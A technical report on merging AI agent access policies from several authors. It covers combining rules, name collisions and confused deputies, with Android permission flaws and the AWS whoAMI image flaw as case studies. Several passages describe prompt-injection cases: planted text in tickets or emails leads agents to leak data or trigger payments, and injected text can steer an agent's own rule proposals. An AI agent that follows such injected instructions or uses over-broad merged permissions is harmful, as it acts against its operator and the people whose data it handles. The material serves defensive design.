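# Confused deputies and name collisions when AI agent policies are merged

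## Policies with several authors, and the ways they are combined

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides, step by step, how to carry out a task described in ordinary language. The agent works with files, web hosts, databases and accounts with outside services. Access rules limit what it can reach, and often more than one party writes them. The company that runs the agent writes some. A service that the agent uses may supply others along with login credentials, and in some systems the agent itself can propose a rule. Software merges these rules into one policy and enforces it.

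An agent can end up with more access than any one of those authors meant to give because of how the software merged their rules. Three one-line rules are enough to cause this, as an example below shows. Two older problems in computer security are relevant. A name collision occurs when two different things have the same name and software treats the name as unique. A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority for a caller who lacks it.

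### Authors, layers and the effective policy

OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents inside a sandbox (an environment closed off from the rest of the machine and the network), has all three kinds of author. The *operator* is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and is responsible for its limits. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* gives the format for the operator's network rules, which list web hosts and the programs that may connect to them. A *provider* is an outside service the agent uses, or the stored record of that service's credentials and access rules. NVIDIA's *Providers v2* describes profiles that bundle the credentials with the access rules, so attaching GitHub to a sandbox also opens GitHub's hosts, and the operator need not copy the same rules into every sandbox. The agent can become an author through the process described in NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor*,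 which is off by default. After OpenShell refuses a request, the agent may draft a rule that would permit it, and a developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects the draft.

Access policies had several authors long before agent policies did. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), an industry standard for writing access rules, describes a firm that holds personal data. The data's owner sets some of the terms of disclosure, the firm sets others, and both sets of terms must be combined into one decision. In a large company, the IT, personnel, legal and finance departments may each manage part of the security policy.

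In this report, a *rule* is one statement that allows or denies an action on a resource. A *policy layer* is the set of rules from one author or source. The *effective policy* is the merged result that the software enforces. A *combining rule* is the procedure that turns several layers into one decision, and *precedence* is the order that decides which layer wins when two disagree. In XACML, an OASIS standard, a combining rule is called a "combining algorithm". An XACML policy is a set of rules with an algorithm for combining them, and a policy set is a set of policies with an algorithm for combining those, so a layer corresponds roughly to one XACML policy.

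XACML software can answer a request with Permit, Deny, NotApplicable or Indeterminate. NotApplicable means that no policy fitted the request, and Indeterminate means that the software could not reach a decision, usually because of an error. How the last two are handled matters a good deal for safety. Under *default deny*, the software refuses anything that no rule allows. OpenShell works this way: "If no endpoint matches, the connection is denied." OASIS strongly recommends the same, but also defines a "permit-biased" enforcement point that allows everything except an explicit Deny, and notes that many web servers treat a missing match as permission. With that setting, a rule that accidentally fails to match can let through a request it was meant to block. Not all agents use default deny either. According to OpenCode's *Permissions*, every agent in that coding tool starts from a base rule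 that allows everything, with a prompt before the agent reads the `.env` files in which programmers often keep secrets.

### The main combining rules

| Combining rule | How it decides | Name in XACML |
|---|---|---|
| Union of allows | Layers hold only allow rules, and the software adds them together | None of its own; permit-overrides has the same effect |
| Intersection | Every layer must allow the request | None; nesting other algorithms produces it |
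| Deny-overrides | One deny settles the matter, whatever else the layers allow | Deny-overrides |
| Permit-overrides | One allow settles the matter, whatever else the layers deny | Permit-overrides |
| First match | The first rule in the list that fits the request decides | First-applicable |
| Most specific match | The rule that describes the request most narrowly decides | None |
| Replacement by a higher layer | The highest layer present decides alone | None; first-applicable comes to the same thing if the top layer answers every request |

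Users of XACML may define further algorithms, so anyone who needs a rule that is missing from the right-hand column can add it. OASIS has published one outside the core standard, "on-permit-apply-second", in *XACML 3.0 Additional Combining Algorithms Profile Version 1.0*.

Some of the names are misleading. Under "deny-unless-permit", a single Permit overrides any number of Denies, though the name sounds strict. It is permit-overrides with default deny built in. "Permit-unless-deny" lets a Deny override a Permit and is lax only in returning Permit when there is neither a Permit nor a Deny. OASIS suggests both for the top level of a policy because neither can return NotApplicable or Indeterminate.

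Only-one-applicable, another of the standard algorithms, treats overlap as a fault and returns Indeterminate if two policies apply to the same request, even when they agree. It is the only algorithm on OASIS's core list that flags the presence of a second author.

Under the current XACML deny-overrides algorithm, a deny is guaranteed to override an allow only if the software can evaluate the deny rule. Suppose one layer allows a request and another contains a deny rule that the software cannot evaluate, perhaps because a database is down. The algorithm returns Indeterminate, and the outcome then depends on the enforcement point. A deny-biased enforcement point refuses the request, a permit-biased one lets it through, and OASIS leaves the behaviour of the basic kind undefined. An older version of the algorithm for combining policies returned Deny in this case.

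The same two rules can have different effects in different coding agents. For example, one rule might allow every `git` command while another requires a human's confirmation before `git push`, which sends code to a shared server. Claude Code asks for confirmation because it checks its lists in the order deny, ask, allow and stops at the first match, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. Docker's agent tool checks deny, allow, ask, so the broad allow rule matches first and the push goes ahead without confirmation. In OpenCode the last matching rule wins, so the result depends on which rule was written second. A developer who copied these rules from Claude Code to Docker's tool would lose the confirmation step without seeing an error.

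Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, ranks rules by author before anything else. Each rule has a priority from 0 to 999, and the formula in Google's *Policy engine* is

final priority = tier base + (priority / 1000)

where the base is 4 for a user's rules and 5 for an administrator's. A user's rule can therefore reach 4.999 at most, and an administrator's weakest rule, at 5.000, still beats it. That holds for allows as well as denies. If an administrator allows a tool and a user, being more careful, denies it, the tool stays available. Ranking by author protects the administrator's intentions, which may or may not be the tighter ones.

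Most products mix combining rules. OpenCode applies the last match among its ordinary rules, but when one operation touches several files, a deny for any of them blocks the whole operation. A separate layer of "policies" runs after everything else and can turn an allow into a deny but never grant access. OpenShell takes the union of provider rules and the operator's own, unless someone has set a global policy for all sandboxes, which then replaces the rest. Working out what an agent can reach therefore requires knowing which mechanism applies at each step.

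### Three rules, two hosts

A company runs an agent that prepares a monthly report. As operator, the company writes one rule, which allows `records.example`, the host with its customer records. It wants the agent to read the records but not send them outside. It also attaches a file-sharing service so that colleagues can fetch the finished report, and the service's profile adds a rule that allows `share.example`. Partway through, the agent has read what it needs and proposes a rule that denies `records.example`, to give up access it no longer uses, and someone approves it. Default deny applies throughout.

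| Combining rule | `records.example` | `share.example` | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit-overrides | Open | Open | Each host has one allow, and one is enough |
| Deny-overrides | Closed | Open | The agent's deny beats the operator's allow; nobody denied the second host |
| Intersection | Closed | Closed | Neither host has an allow from every layer |
| Replacement by the operator's layer | Open | Closed | Only the operator's list counts, and the second host is not on it |

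Two hosts can be open or closed in four combinations, and each of the four combining rules produces a different one. In the top row, the operator opened one host, the provider opened the other, and the agent opened neither, but the effective policy opens both. An agent with that policy can read customer records and upload them to an outside service, which no author's layer permits on its own. The agent's attempt to narrow its own access also has no effect, because permit-overrides ignores a deny once anyone has allowed the same request.

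Under first match, the result depends on the order of the layers. Both hosts are open if the operator's layer comes first, then the provider's, then the agent's, but `records.example` is closed if the agent's layer comes first. Most specific match needs a second rule to break the tie between the operator and the agent, because both name the same host exactly. It also favors providers, who know their own hosts in detail and so tend to write more specific rules. If the operator had denied every host ending in `.example`, the provider's rule for one exact host would still take precedence.

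In the deny-overrides row, the host that the operator never mentioned stays open, although people often treat this rule as the safe choice. The operator meant the list to be complete, but leaving a host off it does not deny that host, and default deny refuses a request only when no layer mentions it. When the layers contain only allows, deny-overrides gives the same results as a plain union.

In a flat list, an operator who wants to allow only `records.example` can't do it with a rule that denies all hosts, because that rule also blocks `records.example`. A rule that denies all hosts except `records.example` works, but OASIS calls this a negative rule and advises using such rules with care or not at all. It is cleaner to nest the policies, combining the operator's own rules by deny-unless-permit and then combining the layers by deny-overrides. The operator's layer then returns Permit for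 `records.example` and an actual Deny for every other host, so hosts the operator didn't mention are denied even if another layer permits them. If all the layers do the same, the result is the intersection of what they permit.

A merge that provably can only narrow access is less convenient than one that can add it, which is probably why not all products adopt that protection. The company attached the file-sharing service on purpose, but under the nested arrangement the service does not work until someone adds its host to the operator's list by hand. Provider profiles exist to spare operators that work. They do so by adding access automatically, which is also what makes the merge risky.

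### Naming, precedence and merge semantics

When a merged policy grants too much, three different things may have gone wrong.

In a naming failure, a rule matches the wrong thing or misses the right one. Google documents an example in Gemini CLI, where an underscore in a tool server's name can make the software misidentify the server a rule refers to, so that security rules "fail silently". OASIS describes an engineering department that lets everyone except secretaries change its source code. The department merges with another, where people in the same job are called administrative assistants, and unless someone edits the policy, the administrative assistants can change the code. OASIS remarks that such problems are easy to avoid when one person administers all the policies.

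In a precedence failure, each rule matches what it should, but the wrong author's rule takes effect. For example, if an operator's rule denies access to a host, a later rule from the agent allows it, and the software applies the last matching rule, the agent has overruled the operator responsible for it.

In a failure of merge semantics, the merged policy allows something that none of the original policies was meant to allow. This can happen even when every name is correct and their authors agree. The union of the operator's list and the provider's list in the example above fails this way, and would do so even if the agent had proposed nothing.

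The distinction is useful because the two kinds of failure need different repairs. A stricter combining rule does not fix a naming failure, because deny-overrides has no effect if the deny rule never matches, and unique names do not narrow a union that permits too much. Some real cases involve both kinds of failure. When two authors use the same label for different rules and the software keeps only one, the name collision causes one author's rule to displace the other's.

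### Accident, intent and prompt injection

Any of these failures can happen by accident, and someone who understands the merge can also cause it deliberately. OASIS describes both possibilities for XACML policy identifiers. Two administrators may carelessly reuse an identifier, so that a reference points to the wrong policy. Where policies come from sources that are not fully trusted, someone could publish a policy under an identifier already in use, with the same effect. Giving each author a separate range of names will prevent most accidents, but it stops deliberate collisions only if the software checks who supplied each policy and rejects names outside that author's range. OASIS recommends this check.

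Prompt injection is a different problem, though discussions of agent security often conflate the two. In a *prompt injection*, hostile text in what a model reads leads it to take actions its operator did not ask for. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of a customer service agent that follows instructions planted in a support ticket and discloses account data. This can happen even when the access rules are exactly as their authors intended.

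The paper defines access control as a function that returns 0 if the proposed action's type is in Allowed(*A*), the set of action types open to agent *A*, and 1, meaning a violation, if it is not. A merging flaw puts something into Allowed(*A*) that does not belong there, whereas a prompt injection changes what the model proposes to do without changing the set. The paper also distinguishes instructions in a prompt, which make bad actions less likely, from access control, which removes them. Similarly, Anthropic says that the Claude Code program, not the model, enforces the permission rules, and that the sandbox is meant to contain commands even after an injection has influenced the model's decisions.

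The two problems make each other worse. An injected instruction to upload customer records fails if the policy opens only one of the two hosts, but succeeds if a careless union has opened both. Careful merging is not a complete solution, because some agents legitimately need both to read private data and to send messages. Kaptein and colleagues observe that ordinary access control cannot distinguish a harmless use of those two permissions from a theft, because its decisions do not depend on the agent's earlier actions.

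Injected text could also reach the rules themselves by one route, the agent's own proposals. An agent that can propose rules is one of the policy's authors, and whatever has steered the model may also have steered the proposal. In OpenShell, a person has to approve each draft rule the agent submits. NVIDIA tells reviewers that the structured rule is the "approval contract" and that the agent's stated reason for requesting the access is only supporting context.

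## The Tymshare compiler that overwrote a billing file

The term "confused deputy" comes from an accident in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy described it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which he called "a nearly true story" because he had changed some inessential details.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory named SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so its staff built the name of a statistics file, (SYSX)STAT, into the compiler. To let the compiler write to that file, they gave it a "home files license", which allowed a program to write to files in its own directory. That directory also held the billing records, in (SYSX)BILL. A user who had learned that file's name gave it to the compiler as the debugging file. The compiler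 overwrote the billing records with debugging output, and Tymshare lost them.

### Who held which authority

| Step | Authority involved |
|---|---|
| Tymshare gives the compiler its license | Tymshare's right to write anywhere in SYSX, lent for the sake of one file |
| A user runs the compiler | The user's own rights, lent for that run |
| The user supplies the name (SYSX)BILL | None; the user could not write to that file, and a name is only text |
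| The compiler asks to open the file | Both sets of rights, with no indication of which one the request relies on |
| The operating system allows it | The license, which covers every file in SYSX |

The operating system checked only whether the compiler could write to the billing file, and the compiler's license allowed it to. The system did not check who had chosen the file, so the overwrite broke no rule that it enforced.

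Hardy considers several repairs to the compiler and rejects them all. It could refuse output files in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to SYSX, and the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code. A check for (SYSX)BILL alone would leave the other sensitive files exposed. The output code was correct when the programmers wrote it but became wrong when someone added the license. To notice the problem, that person would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

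He attributes the overwrite to the compiler having authority from both Tymshare and the user, with no way to specify which it was using. It was supposed to use Tymshare's right to write the statistics and the user's right to write the debugging output. The file name carried no right to use the file, so the operating system accepted any right the compiler had.

Tymshare first tried a new system call that let a program "switch hats", choosing between its own authority and its user's. If the program tried to open the billing file with the user's authority, the request would fail, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two hats, and things other than files also needed protection.

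### A reference that carries its own right

Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass the compiler another for the debugging file. The compiler would write each kind of output using the matching capability, without looking up a name or searching for a permission. A user without a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler, and so could not make it overwrite that file.

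Hardy and his colleagues later built an operating system, KeyKOS, on this principle. They had feared that capabilities would take up most of its storage, but found that their systems were usually smaller than comparable ones based on access lists, because capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms.

In the more familiar arrangement, each file has an access list of who may use it. Many people regarded access lists and capabilities as interchangeable, a belief that Miller, Yee and Shapiro call the Equivalence Myth in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003). The belief comes from a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted operations in the cells. An access list is one column, stored with the resource, and a list of capabilities is one row, held by the program, so both seem to record the same facts.

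Miller and colleagues object that the table is a snapshot that doesn't show how permissions change, and that it hides the direction of the references. An access list points from the file to its users, so a program needs some separate way to refer to the file, normally a name that everyone shares. (SYSX)BILL was such a name, and it identified the billing file without giving any authority to use it. A capability points from the program to the file, so it can both identify the file and authorize access to it. They call this property "no designation without authority" and argue that no access-list system can have it.

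They also define *ambient authority*, which is authority that a program exercises without selecting it. In Unix, for example, a program opens a file by supplying a name and no credential, and the request succeeds if the program's user has permission. A program that cannot tell its permissions apart cannot reserve each one for its proper purpose. Removing ambient authority makes it possible for a program to avoid confusion but does not guarantee that it will. A program with a separate credential for each purpose can still go wrong if it tries them all until one works. They claim only that when a capability makes a reference inseparable from the right to use it, nobody can trick a deputy by designating a resource they have no right to use.

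### What capabilities provably prevent

Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016) that capabilities do not rule out confused deputies altogether, contrary to what some readers believed. They built a small programming language in which every memory location has an owner, and ran it under two sets of rules. Under access control, the system checks authority when code writes to a location. Under capabilities, it stops code from obtaining a write reference that the code is not entitled to use. Access control permits strictly more programs, so the two are not equivalent in this formal setting either.

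Their definition of safety starts from a program *E* with a gap where an attacker can insert code, and a set of locations that the attacker wants to change. Write *E*[*c*] for the program with the attacker's code *c* in the gap. *E* is free from confused deputy attacks if, for every *c* with which it runs to completion and every location *r* in the set, at least one of two conditions holds:

1. **No control.** For every other code *c*′ with which the program finishes, *E*[*c*′] leaves the same value in *r* as *E*[*c*].
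2. **Direct write.** Some code *c*″, running alone with only the attacker's authority, could leave that same value in *r*.

If the first holds, the attacker has no influence over *r*. If the second holds, the attacker has no need of a deputy.

A simplified version of Hardy's compiler fails this test under access control but passes it under capabilities. Under capabilities, the attacker must obtain a file reference before giving it to the compiler, and the rules allow the attacker to obtain references only to files it could write to anyway.

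Capabilities do not prevent a confused deputy attack when the deputy already holds the sensitive reference and the attacker influences only what it writes there. In the simplest example from Rajani and colleagues, a trusted program reads a location the attacker can write to and copies its contents to one the attacker cannot. They compare this to an attack on a database through a web server. The attacker never names the protected location, so there is no forged or borrowed reference to detect. In another example, the attacker sets a true-or-false value that decides which of two numbers the deputy writes.

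The paper proves that capabilities prevent every confused deputy attack if neither the trusted code nor the initial memory contains a write reference to a protected location that the attacker cannot write. Under this condition, the deputy has no sensitive authority of its own, and the paper concedes that such restrictions make the language "useless for almost all practical purposes". Hardy's compiler does not meet the condition because it needs its reference to the statistics file.

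*Provenance tracking* works without such restrictions. The system labels each value with a lower bound on the trustworthiness of everyone whose data contributed to it, and checks the label before a write to a protected location. A simpler version that follows only direct influences, such as copying, stops the copying attack. The full version also follows influence through branches and loops and prevents every confused deputy attack in the language, but it needs more work at run time and halts some harmless programs.

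A customer may legitimately change the bill by submitting a longer program, but not by overwriting it with debugging output. The formal definition therefore lets a programmer mark code as *endorsed*, meaning that it acts on outside input on purpose. Endorsed code is exempt from the definition, whether or not what it writes is sensible.

### AI agents as deputies

Security writers now apply Hardy's term to AI agents, cloud services that act for many customers, and proxies that log in to other services through the OAuth standard. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in five countries released joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). TechInformed reported that the guidance includes a confused deputy scenario.

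*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request, which the agent passes to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. Like Tymshare's operating system, the service can check who is calling but not who chose the action.

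The term "confused deputy" covers two somewhat different situations. In one, the person asking lacks a permission that the agent has. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) represents permissions as a graph that links each user or program to whatever it may access. An agent linked to two people's calendars is a confused deputy if it opens one person's calendar for the other. In the other situation, the user may have every permission needed, but planted text redirects the agent. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses the term this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." This use overlaps almost entirely with prompt injection.

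Common agent software allows both. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, all three limit which tools an agent can use, but none checks whether the values in a call, such as the account receiving a refund, are authorized. (The "capability" in the title means access to a tool, not Hardy's unforgeable reference.) In the paper's test of 27 models, planted instructions presented a forbidden action as part of the task. The cheaper models attempted it in 60% of trials on average and the flagship models in 19%.

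A language model agent differs from Hardy's compiler mainly in how it decides what to do. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that a classical confused deputy can be repaired but a language model is "inherently confusable", because it has no internal boundary between instructions and data. He recommends limiting the damage with ordinary code outside the model. For example, he cites a rule that an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. This is close to provenance tracking, in which a value is only as trustworthy as its least trusted source.

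Capabilities can limit the damage too. The security company Semgrep, in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), notes that an agent connected to files, email and a command shell holds the union of their permissions, so an instruction in an email can cause it to run shell commands. Semgrep proposes giving the agent a short-lived token for each task, for example to read one folder of reports. A planted instruction to delete files would then fail. But capabilities don't eliminate confused deputies, as both Semgrep and Surapani and colleagues suggest they do. An agent with permission to read those reports and write a summary can still be influenced by a report to write a false one, and Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities cannot stop this kind of influence. Surapani and colleagues also note that a capability for a whole email service is too broad, and they found no agent framework that applies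 the approach end to end.

### When the deputy is the policy merger

The software that merges access rules can also be a confused deputy. It can write any entry in the effective policy, but a provider should control only the entries for its own service. In a name collision, a provider's rule can displace an operator's rule with the same label, even though the provider has no right to edit the operator's rule. Like the file name (SYSX)BILL, the label arrives as plain text, and the change succeeds because the merging software has permission to make it.

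Capabilities would help with this collision. If each author had a reference only to its own part of the policy, the provider could not designate the operator's entry. But capabilities would not stop the merger from copying an overly broad provider rule into the agent's policy, because the merger is authorized to write there. This matches the copying attack in Rajani and colleagues' paper, and their result suggests that the merger must track who wrote each rule and check that before applying it.

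The check cannot forbid all outside influence, since providers are supposed to affect the policy. Endorsing the whole merger would exempt it from the definition and leave nothing to prove. A narrower endorsement is more useful, such as a person's approval of a single proposed rule. OpenShell requires this for rules that its agents draft. Mellafe Zuvic would not accept even that, because he requires that no part of a policy come from a model's output, directly or indirectly. His reason is that the injection that corrupts an agent's action could also corrupt the rule used to judge it.

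David C's pessimism about language models does not apply to the merger, which is ordinary code that programmers can test and repair. But a bad merge does longer-lasting damage than Hardy's compiler, which misused its authority in a single write. The merge creates a permission that remains until someone corrects the policy. Checking the agent's calls against that policy will not reveal the error, because the policy allows them.

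Some merging failures involve no confused deputy. In the earlier example of the customer records and the file-sharing service, the operator and the provider each opened a host they were entitled to open, so the merger did not act on behalf of a party that lacked authority.

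## Names claimed by another party: Android permissions and Amazon machine images

Android and the cloud platform Amazon Web Services (AWS) have both had security flaws because software accepted a name without checking who owned it. On Android, the name identified a permission that protects an app's data. On AWS, it identified the disk image from which a new server starts. Neither case involves an AI agent, but software that merges agent policies also relies on names to tell rules apart. The repairs took three forms.

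### The first app to define a permission

Android apps can share data and functions with each other, and a developer can restrict that sharing with a *custom permission*. The developer writes the permission's name, which is plain text, and its protection level into the manifest, a file that describes the app to the operating system. Li, Diao and colleagues describe three main levels in *Android Custom Permissions Demystified* (2021). Android grants a *normal* permission automatically to any app that requests it, and asks the user before granting a *dangerous* one. It grants a *signature* permission only if the requesting app and the defining app are signed with the same certificate, which usually means that one company made both. About a quarter of the 208,987 apps they scanned defined custom permissions, and about 65% of those permissions were signature-level.

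In Android 4.4 and earlier, several apps on one phone could define a permission with the same name. Android then used the protection level from the app installed first, according to Android Developers' *Android 5.0 Behavior Changes*. Suppose a banking app protects its account records with a signature permission, so that only the bank's other apps can read them. A stranger's app, already on the phone, has defined a permission with the same name at the normal level. Android keeps the stranger's definition, so the stranger's app can hold the permission without a matching signature, and the user sees no warning.

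CommonsWare's *Vulnerabilities with Custom Permissions* (2014), a blog post for Android developers, called this rule "first one in wins". It amounts to the first-match combining rule, with the rules ordered by when the user installed each app. Android already refused to install an app whose package name duplicated another's, but it allowed duplicate permissions, which let two cooperating apps define the same permission and work together whichever one the user installed first. The post's author had recommended this technique before he saw the danger, and he apologised for missing it. Android's security team told him that the rule was "working as intended".

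Google changed the rule in Android 5.0 so that only one app on a device can define a given permission name, unless the other apps that define it are signed with the same key. Android blocks the installation of any app that breaks this rule. After a phone updated to Android 5.0, the system also rechecked its existing apps and did not reinstall any whose permission name another developer's app had taken.

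The new rule treats a duplicate name as an error, much as XACML's only-one-applicable algorithm treats overlapping policies. But a signing key shows only whether two apps have the same signer, not who is entitled to the name, so the first app installed still gets it. That app can no longer weaken the protection of another developer's app that defines the same name, because Android will not install the two together.

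This created new problems, which CommonsWare's *Custom Permission Vulnerability and the 'L' Developer Preview* (2014) found by testing a preview of the release. Android rejected the second app even if both definitions were identical, so apps from different developers could no longer cooperate by defining the same permission. A plugin that defined its host's permission would prevent the user from installing the host. Any app could also keep Adobe Reader off a phone by defining one of Reader's permissions, deliberately or by accident. Accidents were plausible, since Google notes that developers may pick up permission definitions from shared libraries and sample code.

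Android 12 made cooperation between developers easier by letting a developer list other developers' certificates in a signature permission (Android Developers, *Define a custom app permission*). Android then grants the permission to apps signed with those certificates.

### Grants that outlived their definitions

The Android 5.0 rule governs who may define a permission name when an app is installed. It does not settle what happens to access already granted if a developer changes the definition or a user removes the app that supplied it. Android treated custom permissions, which untrusted developers write, like system permissions, which Android's makers write to guard the phone's own resources. Tuncay, Demetriou and colleagues (2018) traced two classes of flaw to this practice in *Resolving the predicament of Android custom permissions*.

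Android sorted dangerous permissions into groups such as "phone" and "SMS". Once a user had granted an app one permission in a group, the app could get the others without asking the user again. Developers could also put custom permissions into these system groups. An app could therefore receive a normal permission automatically and later redefine it as dangerous, and Android would treat the old grant as the user's consent to the whole group. Google's first fix, Android Open Source Project's *Don't allow permission change to runtime*, stopped apps from changing a permission's level to dangerous.

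Li and colleagues found another way to get the same result and suspected there were more. They built CuPerFuzzer, a tool that runs random sequences of ordinary operations and then checks which permissions an app holds. Each test began on a freshly reset phone with one or two test apps that defined a custom permission and requested it along with system permissions. The tool then performed up to five operations, such as installing an altered version of an app, uninstalling it, or updating the phone from Android 9 to Android 10. It never approved a permission on a user's behalf, so any dangerous permission an app held afterwards was evidence of a flaw.

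The team ran 40,195 tests on four Pixel 2 phones over about 13 days. In 2,384 of them, an app obtained a dangerous permission without consent. The researchers reduced these cases to 30 minimal sequences, which they traced through Android's source code to four design flaws. One short sequence involving a system update accounted for 1,904 of the 2,384 cases, so the total is a poor measure of how many separate problems Android had. No app in the tests obtained a signature permission under the wrong certificate, because Android compares certificates before granting one.

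| Flaw | What went wrong | Repair that the researchers proposed | Public identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangling permission | Android deleted a definition but left apps holding the permission, and a later definition with the same name inherited those grants | Revoke the grants when the definition goes | CVE-2021-0307 |
| Inconsistent groups | Android read group membership from two lists that disagreed | Remove the conflicting entries | CVE-2020-0418 |
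| Elevated permission | An Android update added a system permission whose name an app was already using, and the system took over the name but kept the app's grant | Revoke the grants when the system takes the name | CVE-2021-0306 |
| Inconsistent definition | The system's record of a permission differed from the app's manifest, and a restart applied the manifest's version without asking the user | Revoke the grants when an update changes the definition | CVE-2021-0317 |

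Google rated all four flaws High. In all but the group flaw, access granted under one definition of a permission remained valid under another because the name had not changed. The user had agreed to something else or had never been asked.

Two of the flaws came from Google's earlier repairs. In 2014, Xing and colleagues reported that an app could define a name before a new Android version used it, and then own the system permission after the upgrade. Google made the system take back the name but left the grants in place, which produced the elevated permission flaw. Google also blocked changes of a permission's level to dangerous. This produced the inconsistent definition flaw, because the system's record kept the old level while the app's manifest contained the new one. Both repairs blocked the reported attack but did not account for what else depended on the name.

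Google described the dangling permission flaw as an automatic grant "due to a confused deputy" in the public record reproduced by CIRCL's *CVE-2021-0307 (GCVE-0-2021-0307)* (2021). The deputy is Android's permission manager, which has the authority to grant any permission and used it for an app that had supplied only a definition with a familiar name. According to the same record, an attack needs no action from the user. Li and colleagues were more cautious about how practical the attacks were. Some depended on a user removing and reinstalling an app, and the researchers had not tested whether people would.

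Google patched the group flaw in November 2020, according to MITRE's *CVE-2020-0418* (2020), and listed patches for the other three the following January in the Android Open Source Project's *Android Security Bulletin* (2021). One of the code changes, Moltmann's *Revoke permission on non-runtime -> runtime upgrade* (2020), removes existing grants when a permission of any other level becomes one that needs the user's approval. An earlier version covered only normal permissions. A comment in the copy of Android's code kept by e Foundation, which develops an Android-based phone system, gives the broader rule that apps must lose a permission if a different app comes to define it or if its protection level rises.

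That is close to the researchers' general guideline, which is to revoke grants whenever a permission's owner, group or protection level changes. They preferred it to an earlier proposal to separate custom and system permissions, with a different naming convention for each. They argued that separation would require heavy changes to Android and would not stop two records of the same permission from becoming inconsistent. But their results indicate that separate names for system permissions would have prevented the elevated permission flaw, although a custom permission could still have remained after its definition was removed.

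In an extended version of the study, Li and colleagues ran 119,418 tests and raised the number of design flaws to six. One of the added flaws arises because Android checks only the name of the permission an app holds when the app tries to use a protected resource. If a developer tightened a permission from dangerous to signature, an app that the user had approved earlier kept its access despite having the wrong certificate. Google rated this flaw Low. Li and colleagues' status page lists it as confirmed but, unlike several of the others, not as fixed.

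### A server image from the wrong publisher

An Amazon Machine Image (AMI) is a template with an operating system and other software, from which a customer starts a virtual server on Amazon's EC2 service. Each image has a unique identifier, but a customer who wants the newest version of Ubuntu Linux usually does not know it, so scripts often search Amazon's catalogue for a name pattern and take the most recent match. Anyone can publish an image in the public part of that catalogue. The search can be limited to a particular owner, but Amazon does not require it. Without that limit, the script can select a stranger's image that has a matching name and a later date, and the customer's new server then runs the stranger's software inside the customer's account.

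Datadog Security Labs' *whoAMI* (2025) disclosed this flaw on 12 February 2025. Researchers at Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, had noticed the pattern in August 2024. In Hardy's story of the compiler at Tymshare, a user supplied the name of a file that belonged to someone else, whereas here the customer supplies an innocent name and a stranger supplies the image it refers to. The script has the customer's authority to start servers, and the name does not identify the image's owner.

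Datadog found that the flaw affected about 1% of the organisations it monitors, and estimated that it probably reached thousands of AWS accounts. It also estimates that 1% of all organisations using AWS were affected, which assumes that Datadog's customers are typical. The researchers found the mistake in public code in Python, Go and Java, in Bash scripts, and in files for Terraform and Pulumi, which set up servers from written descriptions.

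Amazon had made the same mistake. In coordination with AWS, the researchers published two exact copies of official Amazon images under matching names, then recorded tens of thousands of events showing systems inside AWS retrieving them. They reported this on 16 September 2024, and AWS fixed it three days later. AWS said the systems were not used in production and had no access to customer data. A public AWS tool for starting servers had the same flaw. AWS fixed the tool and issued a security advisory, but rejected a request for a CVE number. Amazon's documentation already warned customers to specify an owner, yet its own engineers had not done so, which is good evidence that a warning was not enough.

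AWS's public statement began, "All AWS services are operating as designed." Android's security team had defended the "first one in wins" rule in much the same way. Datadog agreed that the error was the customer's under AWS's division of responsibility. After examining its logs, AWS reported that only the authorised researchers had used the technique. Harmful images have still appeared in the public catalogue, and Datadog cites cases, separate from this technique, that other researchers investigated in 2018 and 2020.

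On 1 December 2024, before the disclosure, AWS introduced a setting called Allowed AMIs. An administrator lists the accounts whose images the organisation trusts, and users can then find and start only images from those accounts. AWS (2025) acknowledged that, until then, a customer could use any public image or any image that someone had shared with the account, "regardless of its origin or trustworthiness".

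### What each repair leaves to the user

Android's rule about signing keys requires the least effort from users, because the system applies it at every installation and nobody needs to know which key is the right one. Users can still face a blocked installation, with no indication of which app has the better claim to the name. Developers have more to do. Google recommends that they build permission names from the app's full package name, which makes accidental collisions unlikely. However, *Understanding the bad development practices of Android custom permissions in the wild* (2025) analysed 83,085 apps and found at least one bad practice with custom permissions in more than 26% of them. Some other systems avoid conflicts over names by making each name relative to a key, so two signers can use the same word for different things.

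Android's repair would need care in a policy merger. Blocking the second app is safe on a phone because the data that needed protection never arrives. In a policy merge, the second rule might be the operator's deny, and if the software rejected it as a duplicate because a provider's rule had already taken its label, the agent would run without the deny. To prevent this, the software would have to abort the merge or give the operator's rule the label regardless of which rule came first. A similar choice arises when two servers offer an agent tools with the same name.

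Putting an owner in the lookup solves the whoAMI problem, and Datadog says any of the accepted owner values is enough. But the customer has to find the publisher's account number and include it in every script, and a script that omits it still appears to work. Amazon also accepts the word `amazon` as an owner, which covered about 220 verified accounts in December 2024, so a customer who uses it is trusting all of them. Terraform's AWS software has warned about searches without an owner since version 5.77, released in November 2024, and its developers planned to turn the warning into an error in version 6.0, which would make the owner compulsory, but only for Terraform users.

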